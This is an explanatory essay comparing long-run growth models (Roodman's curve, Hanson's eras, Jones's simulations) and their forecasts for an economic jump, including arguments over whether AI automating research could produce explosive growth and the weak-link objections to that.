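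Separate continents would give independent tests, since each should have accelerated on its own if size drives growth. Roodman considered such tests but dropped them. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that testing it alone changes little. For the Americas before Columbus, McEvedy and Jones give figures for only seven dates, and their figures for Africa are no better.

Garfinkel used genetic evidence in a draft but later agreed that it probably cannot show how fast the total population was growing. A commenter had explained that geneticists' "effective population size" is different from the total number of people. If one tribe wiped out another and took its land, the effective size could collapse while the total population rose. Archaeological counts are still the most promising evidence, provided that researchers can correct them for changes in how people lived.

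Someone could compare a three-era model with an accelerating one without new data, by fitting both to the same series with the same kind of random shocks and penalizing each for its number of parameters. Neither side in the exchange did this. Roodman's formal test compared his curve with a single exponential, which hardly anyone defends for the whole record. Christiano predicted that Roodman's model would outperform a set of joined exponentials on China's population, the best of the early series, despite having fewer parameters, but he did not run the comparison.

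Each year's new figures for world product also help test the two accounts. In Roodman's fit, growth should already be well above its recent rate and rising, so every further decade of steady growth at 3 or 4 per cent is evidence against the curve. It would be weaker evidence against growth eras, though it would rule out Hanson's own industrial doubling time of 6.3 years.

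## What each growth model says about the date of the next jump

Roodman's curve and Hanson's growth eras both give dates for another jump. How far to trust those dates depends partly on how well a growth model can date the jump that has already happened. Charles Jones examined this in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), using a simulation that runs from 25,000 BC to beyond the present.

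### Moving the last jump by three centuries

Jones's equation for invention here counts only inventors, R, instead of the whole population:

gain in A = g × R^ψ × A^φ

Jones set ψ at ¾, because two people sometimes have the same idea, and φ at ½, because old discoveries help with new ones. In his model, people move to whichever work pays better, so the share of workers who invent equals the share of output that inventors receive, whether through patents, prizes or rich patrons. As incomes rise, fewer people die, and families at first have more children and later fewer.

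In this model, a large and lasting rise in living standards is inevitable if ψ ÷ (1 − φ) exceeds land's share of output. With Jones's values, the ratio is 1.5 and land's share is one third, so better techniques eventually more than make up for the shortage of land. If φ were −2, the ratio would be 0.25, and the population would keep growing without people ever getting richer.

In Jones's first simulation, inventors receive a constant 0.5 per cent of output. Income per person stays almost flat for thousands of years and rises steeply at about the right time, but the simulated population is too large. To match Kremer's population figures exactly, Jones let the inventors' share change from one date to the next and added temporary falls in productivity where population hardly grew. On these estimates, people had 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as they did after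 25,000 BC. This increase is the product of a factor of 108 from the larger population, about 4 from building on earlier discoveries, and 245 from better rewards for inventors.

Jones then reran the simulation with the inventors' share held at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4 per cent, instead of rising to 5 per cent in the twentieth. An industrial revolution still happens, but more than 300 years later.

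This shows how easily the date moves, but it is weak evidence about inventors' rewards, because nobody measured them. Jones assumed the 5 per cent and chose every earlier share to fit the population estimates. Some of the resulting shares are hard to believe. Inventors receive a larger share of the world's output between 1000 and 500 BC (0.47 per cent) than in the nineteenth century. They receive nothing between 500 BC and AD 600, so the model has no invention in the period when glass-blowing and the Roman water mill appeared. They also receive nothing in the seventeenth century, when English productivity was probably starting to grow. The simulation puts the peak of income growth at around 2125, although growth in world income per person seems to have peaked in the 1960s.

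### Dates from the long record

The models described so far disagree about whether there will be another jump at all.

| Model | Date of the next jump | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential growth | none | The percentage growth rate never changes |
| Linear growth with rare breaks | no date | Breaks come at random, with the same chance every year |
| Hanson, eras added together | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | Each era multiplies world product about as much as an earlier one did |
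| Hanson, eras blended | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | The same |
| Hanson, eras blended, other count | 2067, 2075 or 2120 | Each era's own output multiplies about as much as an earlier era's did |
| Roodman, world product | 2047 | Growth keeps rising with the size of the economy |
| Roodman, population only | 2175 | The same, for population |

Linear growth allows for jumps if the yearly gain can change. Philippon suggests a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of a break each year, which implies a 31 to 52 per cent chance of at least one between 2026 and 2100.

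Hanson dates the next jump by counting doublings of world product, which doubled 8.7 times while foraging dominated and 7.5 times under farming. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings, it ends in 2066 or 2032 in the version that adds the eras together. The puzzling 58-year term lasted only 3.2 doublings, which would give an end date of 1963. Hanson's latest date, 2162, assumes 16 doublings, about the number of times the largest animal brains doubled in size over 550 million years. Hanson concedes that brain growth is not obviously comparable with economic growth.

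In the blended version, which Hanson prefers, the farming and foraging eras put the next jump in 1976 and 1996, and both years passed without one. Hanson also tried counting only the doublings of the new era's own output, which moves the dates to 2067 and 2075, about 90 and 80 years later.

The forecast of how fast the next era will grow uses the same reasoning. In the blended version, the industrial economy doubles about 147 times as fast as the farming economy did, and the two earlier changes were of similar size. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But world product took 19 years to double after 2000, and dividing that by the same ratios gives four to seven weeks. In the version that simply adds the eras, the ratios vary much more, and the next doubling time ranges from 18 days to four years. In Hanson's illustration of a doubling time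 of 2.3 weeks, growth speeds up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had since two million BC.

Roodman's median date of 2047 has a standard error of eight years. Starting the data in one million BC gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the figures after 1950 are for every ten years or every year. Lowering all the old figures within their margins of error gives 2050, and raising them gives 2043. So the poor quality of the ancient data has surprisingly little effect on the date.

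Recent growth affects the date far more. The faster the economy is growing, the sooner the curve reaches its end date. The curve implies growth of 6.5 per cent for 2019, which puts the end date 28 years away. Actual growth has averaged 3.7 per cent since 2000, which puts it 49 years away, in 2068. If growth stays at 3.7 per cent, the date moves a year later every year and is never reached.

Roodman calculates that, if his equation is correct, the chance that growth never explodes, starting from the world product of 2019, is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The 1960 population formula also fitted two thousand years of data closely, but its end date passed on 13 November 2026.

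Roodman does not expect infinite output either, and treats the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. The curve is based on a model in which technology, capital, population and skills all grow by reinvestment of output. Roodman ran it twice, starting population at 1 both times and everything else at 0.03107 in one run and 0.03117 in the other. The poorer economy decays, while the slightly richer one barely changes for a very long time and then explodes around 1800, a date Roodman picked for realism. Such a model almost never produces steady growth unless the modeler assumes that one of the inputs grows steadily by itself. When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the explosion came about a thousand years sooner and output then crashed to zero.

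Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that the choice between the curve and the eras matters little, since both point to a dramatic acceleration this century. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models use largely the same figures for early population and assume that growth will accelerate again, as it has before. Neither explains why a jump would happen at any particular time, which would require a theory of what would speed up invention.

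### Output that buys researchers

Scott Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence could restore the broken feedback loop between output and invention. This depends on computers being able to do research. If they can, a richer economy can buy more computers whatever happens to the birth rate.

Jones's equation shows when this would produce acceleration. Dividing it by A gives

growth rate of A = g × R^ψ × A^(φ − 1)

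With a fixed number of researchers and φ below 1, growth slows as A rises, because ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that better technology pays for more artificial researchers, so that R rises in proportion to A^κ. Then

growth rate of A = constant × A^(ψκ + φ − 1)

Successive doublings of technology take less time if the exponent is above zero and more time if it is below zero. If it is 0.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If it is −0.2, the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. Times in the table are in units of the first doubling time.

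| | Exponent 0.2 | Exponent 0 | Exponent −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.29 | 1 | 3.5 |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| First twenty doublings together | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |

With an exponent of 0.2, infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 times as long as the first. The formula would reach infinity in under eight years if the first doubling took one year, and in about 155 years if it took twenty. So even when acceleration is certain, its date depends on the initial speed.

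With Jones's 1999 values, ψ = ¾ and φ = ½, the exponent is positive if κ exceeds two thirds. Jones now uses ψ = 1 and φ = −2, following later estimates of how much harder research has become, and with those values the exponent is positive only if κ exceeds 3.

### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the substitution explicit in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he kept the old loop, in which more ideas led to more people and so to more ideas, and added one in which more ideas lead to more AI systems and so to more ideas. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that an AI workforce could bring back the increasing returns behind past acceleration. They defined explosive growth as about ten times today's rate, or roughly 30 per cent a year.

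If machines can do every job, an economy can double its workforce by building more machines, which it cannot do with people. Doubling all the inputs doubles output, and any new inventions raise it further. In their review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude for this reason that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough, and notes that in most growth models, fully automating both research and production leads to explosive growth.

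Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, looked at how progress in one kind of research helps the others. Better software can speed up the design of chips, for example, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simple simulation, where AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the formula goes to infinity within six years.

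Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that one of these loops could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for AI that improves software, 65 per cent for AI that designs better chips and 80 per cent for AI that makes more chips. These figures are judgements. Factories take longer to build than programs, so the loop with the best chance of sustaining acceleration is also likely to be the slowest.

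The main worry is that research gets harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chips improving at their usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) replies that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, so in a little over a year it would be possible to run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost. Human institutions took about forty years to make that increase. The comparison is rough, because part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more on hardware. It also assumes that AI can do all of a researcher's job, which the other side disputes.

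### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known case for caution. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, AI could in principle replace people in finding ideas and send growth to infinity, but the sectors that are hardest to improve would hold growth back. Benjamin Jones later applied the argument to research projects. If AI speeds up only some steps, the slow steps soon take up nearly all the time.

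Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, and ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some of them:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes on the tasks in question, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2 per cent of American output, and work done by thinking rather than by hand is about a third. The table gives the rise in output if machines became infinitely productive at those tasks.

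| How easily tasks replace one another | Software | All cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 (the value they prefer) | 0.9% | 19% |
| σ = 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| σ = 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These gains are for a fixed list of tasks. Growth can continue if the list keeps getting longer, and Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from this. They estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call heroic. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, so the historical result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers.

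Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up the search for ideas, and ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in American business generally, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In that case, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year.

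The date in the fast case follows from an equation much like Roodman's. If Φ stands for the strength of the whole feedback and growth starts at rate g₀, the time to infinity is

1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × g₀)

With Φ at 2.06 and starting growth of 4.2 per cent, this gives about 23 years. The full simulation gives about 40, because weak links slow the early stages. For ordinary business Φ is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1, and growth rises very slowly towards 19 per cent a year. If Φ were 0.90, the limit would be 9 per cent. Φ depends on rough estimates of how fast machines improve and how hard ideas are to find, so it is hard to tell from the data whether it is above or below 1.

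These figures come from a March 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti label preliminary. By July, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Jones's fastest scenario had growth of 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Both accept that growth takes off if machines take over nearly all the remaining tasks.

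Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to speed up only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones accepts rapid progress in AI itself, past and future. The delay in his account comes entirely from the rest of the economy.

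### Can AI research speed itself up?

The feedback should appear first in AI research, because AI can itself do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research each chip yields on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone would not sustain the acceleration because the tasks left to people would limit overall progress, and improving capability alone would not because the same number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

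Both therefore have to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. For efficiency, the test is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, which has to be above 1:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 and the 0.86 are yearly growth rates in logarithms. The first is a pooled estimate for efficiency, and the second is for staff at leading AI laboratories, whose number grew about 2.4-fold a year. At 1.07, each doubling of accumulated research would take about 5% less time than the last, a much weaker acceleration than in the example with an exponent of 0.2. Tadepalli's range is 0.45 to 2.52. At the low end, each doubling would take 1.46 times as long as the last, and at the high end, about a third as long.

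The capability condition is met more easily, at 3.45. Tadepalli estimates it from tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. That time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

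The model counts only the computing power that runs artificial researchers. Those researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli notes that a shortage there could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold. How serious this is depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it can't, a million artificial researchers sharing the same chips would learn little more than a thousand. Estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in 2025 range from no substitution to easy substitution, so they leave the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, also names limits on computing power and data as possible brakes. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees raised computing power as a limit in 11 interviews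 and data in 5. Two thought the harder part of research would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can produce any number of ideas.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a field in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. Progress speeds up further progress while this help grows faster than the difficulty of improvement, and increasing difficulty can end the acceleration. Once research is fast, the time needed to develop each generation limits the pace. Companies that learn from one another's improvements can set off acceleration across the field even when none could do so alone.

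### The evidence so far

Most evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that build AI. Tadepalli notes that these companies report working faster with it, but each publishes different statistics and there is no agreed measure. Favaro and Wright sorted the research at one of them, Anthropic, into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had taken over each, but they published only overall shares. The growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete is easier to check. However, Tadepalli uses an estimate that only 46 per cent of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power, which could not contribute if the number of chips stayed fixed.

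The models already imply very different growth rates for the wider economy. With an end date of 2047, Roodman's curve puts growth in world product at almost 9 per cent a year in 2026, more than twice the 2000–2019 average of 3.7 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti's fast case starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020 and passes 6 per cent by 2030, although by Roodman's figures American income per person has grown by only about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Their slow case starts at 2 per cent, close to that long-run average, but constant growth of 2 per cent fits the average just as well. The six-year explosion in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues assumes that AI does all software research, so ordinary growth before AI can do that is not evidence against it.

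Waiting a few years may not help much either. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth follows almost the same path for about 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for ever. After that, growth explodes in the first case and slows down in the second.
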